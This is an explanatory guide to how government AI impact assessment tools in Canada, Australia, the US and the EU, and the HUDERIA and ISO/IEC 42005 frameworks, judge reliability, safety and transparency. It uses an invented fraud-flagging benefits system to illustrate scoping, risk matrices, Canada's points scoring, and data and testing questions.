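# How AI impact assessments examine reliability, safety and transparency

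## What an AI impact assessment is

An AI impact assessment is a structured document that records what an AI system is for, whom it could harm, and what evidence shows that it is fit for use. An organisation writes the assessment before deploying the system and revises it while the system is in use. Governments in Canada, Australia and the United States have each adopted a version for their own departments. In May 2025, the international standards organisation ISO published ISO/IEC 42005, which gives guidance to any body that develops, provides or uses AI (ISO, 2025). Canada's federal government calls the document an algorithmic impact assessment, and Australia's first draft was called an "AI assurance framework".

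Most assessments examine a use case, meaning one system used for one purpose in one setting. Assessing the software alone would reveal little, because a text classifier raises different concerns when it sorts a department's post than when it ranks asylum claims. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, usually writes the assessment but relies heavily on the developer, the organisation that built or sold the system, for technical answers. An affected person is anyone the system helps to make decisions about or could harm through its outputs, including people who never use it.

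In *Assembling Accountability*, the research institute Data & Society sees promise in impact assessments because they combine an account of a system's actual and potential harms with a means of identifying who must remedy them. A list of risks that doesn't identify who is responsible provides only the first part. The institute also warns against falling back on self-assessment, which is how both the Canadian and Australian forms begin.

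### Who writes it, when, and what it decides

In the Australian government, an assessing officer completes the assessment form and an approving officer signs off on it, including its risk ratings. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) leaves the choice of assessor open, so it could be a data or risk specialist or a project officer from the team that wants the system. Each use case within the policy also has an accountable owner, whom the agency allows to act as assessor or approver. This is practical for a small team, but someone already committed to a project may end up judging it.

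The Canadian form, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, is a questionnaire with 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation. The Secretariat advises departments to answer it as a multidisciplinary team and expects them to involve their lawyers and privacy officials. Departments complete it at the start of the design phase, when the answers can still shape the project, and again before the system goes into production, to check that the answers match what the developers built. They publish the second version and then review it on a schedule. Australian officials also start their assessment during design and revise it as they learn more.

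The result of an impact assessment informs a decision to go ahead, change the plan or stop. If an Australian assessing officer rates any risk medium or higher, the officer must complete a full assessment, narrow the system's scope or function until the risk is low, or decline to proceed. The Canadian questionnaire instead produces an impact level, which determines the safeguards the department must apply. Neither result authorises the system's use, and Australia's Digital Transformation Agency explicitly tells officials not to treat its tool as doing so. US federal agencies face stricter requirements. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) describes minimum risk practices that an agency must meet or else stop using the system until it does.

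The result of an assessment can depend heavily on how the assessor treats questions that nobody can answer. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to pick the lowest-scoring option for such questions. On a risk question, that option adds least to the risk score, so a department that knows little about its supplier's data can get a lower score than one that knows the data has serious problems. Australian federal officials are told to choose the higher rating when they are uncertain. A draft *AI Assurance Self Assessment Template* from the Australian Capital Territory tells teams to count unanswered questions as midrange risk, begin with a pilot and watch closely for harm. The Australian instructions seem better, since ignorance about a system is itself a reason for care.

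### An example: flagging benefit claims for fraud checks

Suppose a benefits agency that pays housing support wants to catch more fraud. A software company offers it a system that scores each claim by how likely it is to be fraudulent. Claims that score above a threshold go to investigators. The agency did not build the model, has never seen its training data, and will use the scores on people who cannot switch to another provider.

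Under the Australian guidance, its officials would first describe the problem without mentioning AI. They would then set out non-AI alternatives, such as random checks or matching claims against payroll records. They would list the people the system could affect, including claimants, their children and their landlords, and state what benefit they expect and how they will measure it. They would rate the risks after completing these steps.

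The detailed questions follow. In the terms of this example, the main ones on reliability, safety and transparency are:

- Does the data behind the model resemble the benefits agency's own claims, or did the company train it on another country's?
- How did the company test the model, on what data, and what result would be good enough?
- Will there be a pilot, and if not, why not?
- What happens to a claimant between the flag and the end of the investigation?
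- Can an investigator overrule the score, and does the training equip investigators to do so?
- Who can switch the system off, and how quickly?
- Will claimants learn that software picked out their claim, and can anyone tell them why?
- How can a claimant challenge the outcome?
- How will the benefits agency notice if the flags get worse?

The form also covers fairness, privacy, security, human rights and legal authority, and some of these concerns will conflict. For instance, better data on disability would help the officials check whether the system treats disabled claimants fairly, but collecting it raises a privacy question.

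Almost all of this is harder when the agency buys the system. In the 2024 pilot draft of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Reliability and safety* questions, officials who procure a model had to answer the question "can you explain its suitability for your use case?" To answer honestly, they need test results and data descriptions that only the company holds. The benefits agency has the most leverage to get these documents before it signs the contract, so the current guidance suggests that officials request them in the tender.

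### Reliability, safety and transparency

AI impact assessments use "reliability", "safety" and "transparency" in somewhat narrower senses than the everyday ones. The usual reference is *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework takes several of its definitions from international standards, and NIST is now revising it.

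Reliability is a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. It is broader than accuracy, which is how close the system's results are to the true values. A fraud score that was accurate on last year's claims is not reliable if it becomes inaccurate when the housing rules change. NIST adds robustness, the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, including ones the developer did not foresee.

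In the same framework, a system is safe if, under defined conditions, it does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. That definition comes from engineering and fits a benefits office poorly, because the likely harms there are a missed rent payment or a false accusation. The Digital Transformation Agency uses a broader risk table, which is more useful for systems that sort people. It covers loss of access to services, discrimination, demeaning stereotypes, and harm to people, organisations and the environment, along with privacy, security and public confidence.

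Transparency is the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, knowingly or not. The Australian Government's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019) emphasises affected people, who should be able to understand when AI significantly affects them and find out when they are dealing with it. It also lists other audiences, including operators, accident investigators, regulators and courts. Each audience needs different information, and a website notice is not enough for an investigator.

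A system can pass on one of these counts and fail on another. Suppose, using invented figures, that the benefits agency receives 100,000 claims a year, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The system catches 800 of those and wrongly flags 1,980 of the 99,000 honest claims. It classifies 97,820 claims correctly, so the company can truthfully advertise an accuracy of nearly 98%. A system that never flagged anyone would score 99%, which is one reason to distrust the accuracy figure. Another is that about 71% of the 2,780 claimants the system flags have done nothing wrong.

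Whether that is safe depends on what the benefits agency does when the model flags a file. If a caseworker then checks the file again, mistaken flags mostly take up staff time. If the agency suspends payment until the investigation ends, the same model with the same accuracy leaves nearly 2,000 honest households a year without money they are due.

Good documentation does not fix a bad system either. The company might supply a thorough model card (a developer's published summary of a model's purpose, limits and test results), and the benefits agency might notify every claimant, while the flags remain little better than chance because the model learned from claims made under different rules. NIST notes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that outsiders can hardly tell whether an opaque system has those qualities or keeps them over time. Even if an opaque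 fraud score were right nearly every time, a wrongly flagged claimant could have no way to show the error.

The Australian principles put reliability and safety under one heading, with the summary that AI systems should "reliably operate in accordance with their intended purpose". The longer text adds that systems should not pose unreasonable safety risks. Combining the two could still lead a hurried assessor to offer a test score as proof of safety, and the benefits example shows why a test score is not enough.

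### How it differs from neighbouring checks

Several other documents cover part of the same ground, and officials sometimes offer one of them in place of an impact assessment.

A model evaluation measures how a model performs on chosen test tasks. Its results are evidence for an impact assessment, but they cannot show what a benefits office will do with a flag. A data protection impact assessment, called a privacy impact assessment in Australia and Canada, examines how a project handles personal information and how that could affect people's privacy. The benefits agency could handle every record lawfully and still accuse the wrong people. The Digital Transformation Agency keeps the privacy assessment as a separate document and notes that it may need to come before the AI one.

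A product conformity assessment establishes, before a product goes on sale, that it meets requirements set by law or standards. It covers the product as the developer sells it, whereas an impact assessment covers how one deployer intends to use it. An audit examines a system already in use, or the organisation's records about it, against a standard. It generally deals with what has already happened, while an impact assessment deals with what might happen. This difference becomes less clear once a deployer starts to update its impact assessment with data from live use.

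### Where the method came from

AI impact assessments are modeled on the environmental impact statement, which the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 introduced as a study of what a project would do to its surroundings. Data & Society's *Measuring Justice* describes an early case from 1970, when researchers prepared a statement on the Trans-Alaska Pipeline after officials had permitted the project but before construction began. AI assessments often start at a similar stage, after someone has already decided to buy the system.

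Privacy specialists took up the idea next. Clarke (2004) traces the privacy impact assessment to the 1980s, when it developed from environmental statements and the older practice of technology assessment, and finds that it became more common through the 1990s.

Impact assessments for algorithms came in the following decades. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), published by the AI Now Institute in April 2018, set out a procedure for public agencies. An agency would review a system before acquiring it, disclose it, take public comments, allow a period for challenges on due process grounds, and renew the assessment later. Reisman and colleagues wanted the procedure to help affected communities judge whether a system was acceptable at all, and compared it to environmental assessment.

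Canada made the method compulsory for federal departments in 2019, with its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The Canadian version is more of an administrative tool than the one AI Now had proposed. Departments answer a scored questionnaire, state whom they consulted and publish the result, but the public gets no formal comment period before launch. Some years later, scholars were still debating the basics. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* describes the method as plausible but under-specified, and observes that choices about its scope, methods and purpose determine the kind of governance it makes possible.

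### The working steps

National forms differ in length and wording, but a complete assessment follows much the same sequence of steps. The benefits agency would proceed as follows.

1. Set the level of scrutiny. Officials rate the inherent risk, which is the risk before they add any new safeguards. A system that can interrupt someone's housing support will not rate as low.
2. Ask the questions. The officials work through the form with the people who know the claims process, the law and the technology.
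3. Gather evidence. They fix acceptance criteria before testing, an acceptance criterion being a measurable condition that the system must meet. One might be that no more than a stated share of flagged claimants turn out to be honest. A team that sets the figure after seeing the results can always pass.
4. Have it checked. Someone who did not build the system reads the assessment or tests the system, and records any gaps.
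5. Approve, change or stop. A named official considers the residual risk, the risk that remains once the new safeguards are in place, and decides whether the benefits agency can accept it.
6. Monitor. Staff keep measuring the live system against the same criteria, and collect complaints and successful appeals.
7. Reassess. If the company replaces the model, or the benefits agency extends it from housing support to disability payments, the earlier tests may no longer describe the system in use. Officials then correct the assessment and seek approval again.

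## The main government tools and how they set the level of scrutiny

Setting the level of scrutiny is the first working step of an assessment, and it determines how much of the rest an organisation has to do. A benefits agency whose fraud-flagging system is rated low risk may only need to complete and sign a short form. If the same system is rated higher, the agency may need outside reviewers, a human decision on every claim and approval from the head of the department. Governments set the level in different ways, and the same system can be rated differently depending on the method.

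### Six tools side by side

The Canadian, Australian and American tools bind only government bodies, while the one in the European Union's AI Act will also bind some private companies. HUDERIA and ISO/IEC 42005 are not binding on their own, but a government or a buyer can write them into its rules. HUDERIA belongs to the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The Council of Europe's *Lignes directrices politiques européennes relatives aux discriminations induites par l'IA* describes it as a methodology for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems for human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

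| Tool | Legal force | Who completes it | Format | Publication | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Mandatory for federal departments under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making | The department, preferably as a multidisciplinary team | Online questionnaire that produces a score and a level from I to IV | The department publishes the final results on a government portal before launch | In force; last major revision June 2025 |
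| Australia: AI impact assessment tool | Government policy requires agencies to assess uses within its scope | An assessing officer; an approving officer signs | Form in 12 sections, with an early exit for low-risk uses | No duty to publish the assessment | Published December 2025; agencies must apply it by 15 December 2026 |
| United States: memorandum M-25-21 | Binding on federal agencies, with exceptions for intelligence and national security | The agency; an internal reviewer comments and an official signs for the risk | No set form; seven required topics | Summaries of waivers and of decisions that a listed use is not high-impact, plus a yearly inventory of uses | In force; agencies had until April 2026 to comply |
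| EU: Article 27 fundamental rights impact assessment | Law | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | Six required topics, on an official template once there is one | The deployer notifies a regulator; public bodies also enter a summary in an EU database | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Council of Europe: HUDERIA | Non-binding guidance | Any public or private body that adopts it | Four-part method | None | Adopted November 2024 |
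| ISO/IEC 42005:2025 | Voluntary standard | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Guidance with an example template | None | Published May 2025 |

Canada's tool is the oldest. The directive behind it took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had a year to comply. Officials have since revised the criteria, requirements and scoring formula, and the team in charge calls the tool a work in progress (World Privacy Forum, 2024). The latest large revision, on 24 June 2025, strengthened senior officials' accountability and the rules on testing and monitoring, and added more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

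In Australia, the obligation comes from the government's AI policy. The Digital Transformation Agency says that agencies "can use" its tool to meet this obligation, so a department may be able to use its own process instead. Because the deadline is still days away, there is little evidence yet on how the final version of the tool works.

The American tool is closer to a table of contents than a form. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), better known as M-25-21, replaced an earlier memorandum from the Biden administration. It lists seven topics that an agency has to cover before it deploys a high-impact system:

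- the purpose and the expected benefit, compared with the existing process
- the quality of the data and its fitness for the purpose
- the potential impacts on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, including those of not using AI
- a schedule for reassessment
- the costs and any savings
- comments from a reviewer inside the agency who took no part in development
- the signature of the person who accepts the risk

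Agencies can arrange these as they like, so two American assessments may look very different. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so if an agency skipped the assessment, a claimant would probably need another legal ground to challenge its decision.

HUDERIA and the ISO standard leave more to the organisation. HUDERIA begins with an analysis of the system's context, which helps an organisation decide how much further work the system needs. It continues with stakeholder engagement, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a mitigation plan. Under ISO/IEC 42005, each organisation should set its own thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses. This suits a multinational company that has to satisfy several regulators, but two organisations can follow the standard faithfully and still give the same system different levels of scrutiny.

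### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), from a Spanish consumer federation, gives the original start date as 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed that date through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The European Parliament's *Simplification de la mise en œuvre des règles harmonisées concernant l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), a resolution of 16 June, contains its amendments to the Commission's proposal for that regulation.

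Under the new regulation, the rules for high-risk uses that the AI Act lists by name, such as decisions on public benefits and credit, apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, apply from 2 August 2028. Article 27 covers only the listed uses, so it applies from the 2027 date. Guides written before the summer of 2026 may still give the old date.

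The Article 27 duty applies to only some organisations that use high-risk systems. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Systems that help run critical infrastructure are exempt. A private employer that buys software to rank job applicants uses a high-risk system under the Act but ordinarily does not have to carry out an assessment.

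A deployer that does owe one has to describe:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the categories of people and groups the use is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints

The deployer may build on an earlier assessment of a similar use, or on one from the developer. If the deployer's data protection impact assessment already answers some of the questions, the new assessment only has to supplement it. The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, and updates the assessment when one of its elements changes.

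Article 27 has no score, no levels and no threshold at which the deployer must stop, and it does not require the regulator's approval. CECU criticises the duty as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond filing the result. The criticism seems fair for Article 27 alone, but other parts of the Act place heavier demands on the system's developer, including risk management and technical documentation that the deployer can use.

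Much will depend on the template. The Act requires the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to write one that makes it simpler for deployers to comply. The office does not appear to have published it yet, so deployers that want to start early must draft their own form from the article or use someone else's.

### Lists of uses and effects

The quickest way to set the level of scrutiny is to name the uses that need more of it. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. One of them covers public benefits and expressly includes fraud detection, so an American version of the benefits agency would start under the stricter rules.

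To rebut the presumption, an official explains in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use does not meet the definition. The agency then publishes a summary of the decision and its justification. Many of these arguments are likely to be about what "principal basis" means. The benefits agency could say that investigators decide whether a claim is fraudulent and that the score only tells them where to look. But the decision to open an investigation rests almost entirely on the score, and if payments stop at that point, the claimant has already been significantly affected. Under the memorandum, a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, which favours the stricter reading. The wording still leaves agencies some room for interpretation, and several reclassified systems in 2026.

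Plainly high-impact systems can also be excused from requirements through a waiver or as pilots. The chief AI officer may waive a requirement after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year and report it to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days. A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the officer has certified it. The agency should let people opt in or out of the pilot where possible, and should still apply the practices where practicable.

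The EU's list names uses more precisely but still leaves some uncertainty. It includes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, but it does not mention fraud checks on benefit claims. The exception for fraud detection is in the entry on credit scoring, so it does not obviously apply to a housing agency. The Act also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but this exemption does not cover systems that profile people. A model that scores individual claimants for likely fraud probably does profile them. On balance, the agency would be wise to treat its system as high-risk, though a lawyer could argue that it is not.

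Australia's scope criteria describe effects and features more than named uses. According to the Digital Transformation Agency, a use is in scope if any one of these is true:

- its use, misuse or failure could lead to more than insignificant harm
- it will materially influence administrative decisions
- the public may interact with the AI, or feel significant effects from it, without human review
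- it is designed to use personal, sensitive or security classified information
- the agency has directed that it counts as an elevated risk

The fraud flags meet at least the first two and the fourth. Grammar checkers and search engines with AI features generally fall outside. The guidance also lists areas that need extra care, including recruitment, policing, health and education, but does not treat everything in them as automatically high-risk.

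An effects test can catch a use that nobody thought to list. But it is circular, because an official has to judge whether a system could cause more than insignificant harm before doing the assessment that is meant to find out. The low threshold helps, because an official who is unsure will usually find some criterion that applies. Lists are quick and predictable, but they treat every system within a category alike. For example, the American list puts a fraud score that prompts a phone call under the same heading as one that cuts off rent support.

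Whether a system must be assessed also depends on how each tool defines the technology it covers. The American memorandum does not cover systems whose behaviour depends only on rules that humans wrote. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that assists or replaces the judgement of a human decision-maker, including rules-based systems. If the benefits agency replaced its model with a hand-written formula that flags anyone whose income rose by a fifth, claimants could suffer the same harm, but only the Canadian directive would still require an assessment. The broader definition seems better where the concern is how the state treats people.

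The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also places systems within scope if they only support an administrative decision rather than make it. An administrative decision is one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Canada gives pilots less leeway than the United States does. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft of the 2025 revision, treats a system as in production once it affects real clients, which can include beta testing.

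### Australia's risk matrix

An Australian agency uses the scope criteria to decide whether to begin an assessment, and a risk matrix to determine how far the assessment has to go. The matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and consequence along the other, and each cell gives a rating such as low, medium or high. Safety engineers and project managers have used such grids for decades.

The assessing officer rates eight categories of risk: access to services, discrimination, stereotyping, privacy, data security, system security, public confidence in government, and harm to people, organisations or the environment. For each category, the officer chooses a likelihood and one of five consequence levels, from insignificant to severe, uses them to find the inherent risk rating, and writes a short explanation. The highest of the eight ratings becomes the overall rating. If all eight are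 low, the officer can recommend ending the assessment at that point. If any is high, an internal governance body also becomes involved.

The benefits agency's system would be unlikely to be rated low risk. In the earlier example, nearly 2,000 honest households a year lose money they are due if payments stop during investigations. That harm is close to certain, and it seems to fit the Digital Transformation Agency's description of a major consequence, which involves significant public harm with distress and potentially lasting damage. Excellent privacy and security would not lower the overall rating, because good ratings in one category cannot offset a bad one in another.

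Risk analysts have criticised matrices for years. The best-known criticism, Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), showed that a typical matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of pairs of risks, and that it can give the higher rating to the smaller risk. This happens because matrices divide continuous quantities into broad bands. For example, a matrix might define "unlikely" as a 1% to 10% chance in a year, "possible" as 10% to 50%, and a "major" consequence as harm to between 100 and 1,000 people.

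- Risk A has an 11% chance of harming 110 people. The officer rates it possible and major, which gives "high". The expected harm is about 12 people a year.
- Risk B has a 9% chance of harming 900 people. The officer rates it unlikely and major, which gives "medium". The expected harm is 81 people a year.

The matrix ranks A above B, although B's expected harm is nearly seven times as large. Cox found that such errors are worst where frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, and many real hazards follow this pattern.

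AI systems make likelihood harder to rate. The fraud model wrongly flags 2% of honest claims, so a wrongful flag is unlikely for any one honest claimant but certain to occur somewhere among 99,000 honest claims. An officer thinking about a single claimant and another thinking about a year's caseload could therefore choose opposite ends of the scale and both be right. Before anyone chooses a rating, an agency needs to decide whether it applies to a single case or a year's operation. A year's operation is usually more sensible for a system that handles thousands of cases.

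Several descriptions in the Australian consequence table mix how badly people are hurt with how many are hurt. Severe harm affects broad segments of the public, while minor harm consists of isolated incidents with mild effects, so it is unclear how to rate an error that ruins one family's life. Some rows also build in the agency's response. A barrier to a service, for example, counts as minor partly because staff fix it once they notice it, so an optimistic officer can assume a prompt repair and lower the rating. For public confidence, the top level includes a minister losing confidence in the agency, which is a real risk for officials but a poor measure of what happens to claimants. The agency does describe its examples as illustrative, so officers can reason beyond them.

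There is still a reasonable case for matrices even if most of these criticisms are right. A public agency considering a new system rarely has figures for the probability of each harm, and a formula based on guesses would only look more exact. A matrix gives legal, technical and front-line staff a common way to argue about a risk. It also records assumptions that a reviewer can dispute, provided the officer fills in the explanations properly.

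Cox's objection is serious for an organisation that ranks dozens of risks and spends money from the top of the list down. It matters less for the Australian tool, which at this stage uses its matrix mainly to check whether every risk is low. Confusing medium and high risks still matters, but rating a medium risk as low matters more because it can end the assessment. The agency makes that mistake less likely by having officers choose the higher rating when they are uncertain or disagree, and by using the highest category rating as the overall rating. As a result, some fairly harmless uses will go through a full assessment. That seems reasonable for an early filter, as long as full assessments do not become so routine that officials copy answers from the last one.

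### Canada's points

Canada sets the level of scrutiny with a points score rather than the officer's overall judgement. Each answer to the 65 risk questions adds points, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat weights the questions by how much risk it thinks they indicate.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
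| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total (raw impact score) | 65 | 169 |

The level depends on the total as a percentage of 169. Level I runs up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV from 76%. A further 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, are about how the department manages the risks. They cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. The tool deducts 15% from the raw score if the department earns at least 80% of these mitigation points, and nothing otherwise.

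Suppose the benefits agency were a Canadian department and its fraud-flagging system scored 90.

1. The raw score is 90 out of 169, or 53%. That is Level III, high impact.
2. The department earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, or 80.5%, which just clears the threshold.
3. The tool deducts 15% of 90, leaving 76.5.
4. The final score is 76.5 out of 169, or 45%. That is Level II, moderate impact.

With 61 mitigation points, the department would have scored 79% and received no deduction, and the system would have been Level III. One more point changes the legal duties, but the 15 points after that have no further effect. Under the published bands, the deduction moves raw scores of roughly 86 to 100 from Level III to Level II, and roughly 128 to 150 from Level IV to Level III.

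A change of level matters because the directive's safeguards depend on the level. Most of the duties in the table below come from the November 2024 draft of the revised directive. The adopted text numbers its clauses differently and may have changed some of the wording, but the draft agrees with the 2023 directive on the human decision and the approval of a Level III system. The entries on peer review and continuity plans come from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

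| Duty | Level III | Level II |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | A human must make it | The system can make it; staff take part in quality assurance and can override it |
| Approval to operate | Deputy head, the department's top official | Assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme |
| Staff training | Recurring, and covers technical aspects | General training suited to each role |
| Notice to clients | Plain-language notice that also directs them to a published explanation | Plain-language notice |
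| Continuity and contingency plans | Needed | Not needed |
| Peer review | At least one expert | The same |
| Explanation when the department refuses a benefit | Reasons for the individual client | The same |

The change in the first row matters most for the claimants. At Level III, an official would have to make the final decision to stop someone's housing support. At Level II, the directive would not prevent the system from making that decision, though other law might.

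The deduction is sensible in that a department that has tested its data, kept audit trails and set up a working appeal process probably runs a safer system, and a reward may encourage others to do the same. But the safeguards that earn the points do not necessarily replace the ones that are no longer required. Good privacy practice, for example, does not make up for the loss of a human decision. The 77 points are also oddly divided. Consultation is worth only 10 and the other measures 67, so a department that consulted nobody could still clear the threshold.

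The rule is also hard to reconcile with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guidance, which states that carrying out the measures required at a given level does not change the level; only a new assessment can. Departments must complete a second assessment before launch, so the two statements can conflict in practice. A project that scored Level III at the design stage could add good safeguards, earn its 62nd mitigation point on the second assessment, and launch at Level II.

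Adding up points also lets low scores in some areas offset a high score in another. A system with the maximum for both impact and decision type but zero elsewhere would have 60 points, or 36%, which puts it at Level II. No real project would score zero on everything else, but the example shows how much the level depends on things like data classification and project structure. The data section alone carries more points than the section on how the system affects people. Under the Australian rule, a single high rating is enough to raise the level of scrutiny.

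Under the Canadian method, two departments that give the same answers get the same level, and outsiders can see which answers produced it. This makes the result easier to check than a rating based on an officer's overall impression. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning model that helps manage the Employment Insurance workload reports a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. These placed the model at Level I, which required no peer review and no notice to clients. Under the November 2024 draft, a Level I system would need a plain-language notice. On an earlier scale from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, with 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points, the model's scores come to 24% and 63%. Three more risk points would have raised such a system to Level II, which requires peer review.

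### Unanswered questions in the Canadian score

Canada instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious on the mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. On the risk questions, however, it can reduce the score enough to lower the level of scrutiny.

If the company supplying the earlier system, with a true raw score of 90, will not say where its training data came from, the department might record 10 fewer points than it would with full information. The total would then be 80, or 47%, and the system would fall to Level II without a single mitigation measure. The full 15% deduction for mitigation is worth 13.5 points at this score, so a few unanswered questions can lower the total nearly as much as a strong programme of safeguards. The data section leaves the most room for this, because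 it carries 55 points and only the supplier can answer many of its questions.

The instruction probably exists because departments know little about a system at the start of design. If every unknown answer received the highest score, ordinary projects might start at Level IV and need the Treasury Board's formal approval before anyone had written code. The second assessment, before launch, should fill in the gaps, and the Secretariat tells departments to have documentary evidence ready. Peer reviewers also check the answers and confirm the level, but only for systems at Level II and above. If a project is rated Level I because its department knew too little, it therefore avoids the reviewers, who are the people most likely to notice the error.

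A department can reduce the problem under the existing rules by scoring the form twice, once with the lowest option for every unknown answer and once with the highest. If both versions give the same level, the missing information does not affect the department's duties at that stage. If they give different levels, the department knows which questions it has to settle with the supplier before signing the contract.

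## Questions about reliability: data, testing and pilots

The reliability questions in an assessment are about whether a system will work on the deployer's own cases. An agency that buys a system starts with little evidence of this beyond the vendor's assurances. In the Australian form, the Digital Transformation Agency asks about data (question 6.1), testing (6.4) and a pilot (6.5). Officials can give plausible answers to all three without knowing how often the system makes mistakes, so the value of the answers depends on how specific they are.

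### Whether the data suits the use

Under question 6.1, officials explain why the data used to train, validate and operate the system suits their use case. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests measuring the data's relevance, accuracy, completeness, timeliness and duplication, and setting minimum thresholds. It warns that a model trained on mostly American data may make poor predictions about Australian matters. The Office of Management and Budget wants a written summary of the data behind a high-impact system, including how it was collected and prepared and why it is fit for the purpose.

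EU law sets a standard for the data as well as requiring a description of it. Article 10 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors (amended text as copied by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Developers must also take account of where and in what setting people will use the system. If a system involves no model training, these rules still cover its test data.

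The benefits agency would give a weak answer if it said only that the company trained its fraud model on "extensive real-world data". A good answer might include details like these invented ones: the company used 400,000 housing claims from another country, 4% of those claimants were self-employed compared with 12% of the agency's own, and claimants there reported their income weekly rather than monthly. An assessor could then tell that the model needs a separate test on self-employed claimants and a check of how it handles monthly figures.

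The labels (the records of which past claims were fraudulent) are often harder to judge than the rest of the data. The benefits agency knows the truth only about claims that someone investigated. If investigators concentrated on tenants of large housing blocks, the records will show more fraud there partly for that reason. A model trained on those records will flag more of the same tenants. Testing the model on the same records would not reveal the problem, because they list undetected fraud elsewhere as honest claims.

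One remedy is to draw a random sample of claims and investigate all of them, whatever the model's score. The agency would then have labels that do not depend on past suspicions. If staff investigated 2,000 claims and found 40 frauds, the agency could also estimate the overall fraud rate at 2%, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. This costs money and bothers honest people, but it is hard to see how else the agency could learn what its investigators have been missing.

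The final test data also has to be separate from the data used to build the model. The Office of Management and Budget encourages agencies to check that vendors have not trained on the test data, because a model that has seen it can look accurate in tests but do worse in real use. The overlap can be accidental. Because housing claims recur, a random split could put a household's March claim in the training data and its April claim in the test data, so the model would partly be recognising households it had already seen. Splitting the data by household and testing on the most recent year avoids this.

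### Whether anyone has tested the system, and with what result

Most of the tools require testing or a description of it, but few require the system to reach a particular result. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, a bank of questions for government teams from the UK's Central Digital and Data Office, requires a team to work out what level of performance the system must maintain in its setting.

| Tool | What it requires on testing | Whether the system must reach a set result |
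|---|---|---|
| Australia, question 6.4 | An explanation that covers any concerns from the tests, or a test plan if there have been none | No; officials should consider acceptance criteria |
| Canada, questionnaire | Answers on whether the department has documented testing processes | No; having the process earns mitigation points |
| United States, M-25-21 | Testing before deployment, and risk mitigation plans that reflect expected real-world outcomes | No figure; the agency needs a plan to stop using a system that performs below an appropriate level |
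| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Tests before sale against metrics and thresholds that the developer has already fixed | Yes, but the developer chooses the threshold |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Documentation of the data, the model and the deployment setting | No; each organisation decides |
| UK toolkit | The required level of performance and how the team measures it | The team sets its own level |

Australia accepts a test plan, which makes sense during design, when there may be nothing to test. But the same answer could still look complete at launch, so an approving officer should want to see test results rather than a plan before signing for live use.

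The American rule is firmer about timing. It requires agencies to test a system before deploying it, even if they can only send queries to the vendor's system and observe the outputs. But an agency could comply despite a poor result if it had also planned for the risks, and it decides for itself what level of performance is "appropriate".

EU developers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The Act does not define the phrase, but a natural reading is a limit with a stated degree of confidence, such as 95% confidence that the system flags no more than 5% of honest claims. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. It also covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. The fraud model would have such a loop if staff used its flags to choose which claims to investigate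 and the model was then retrained on their findings.

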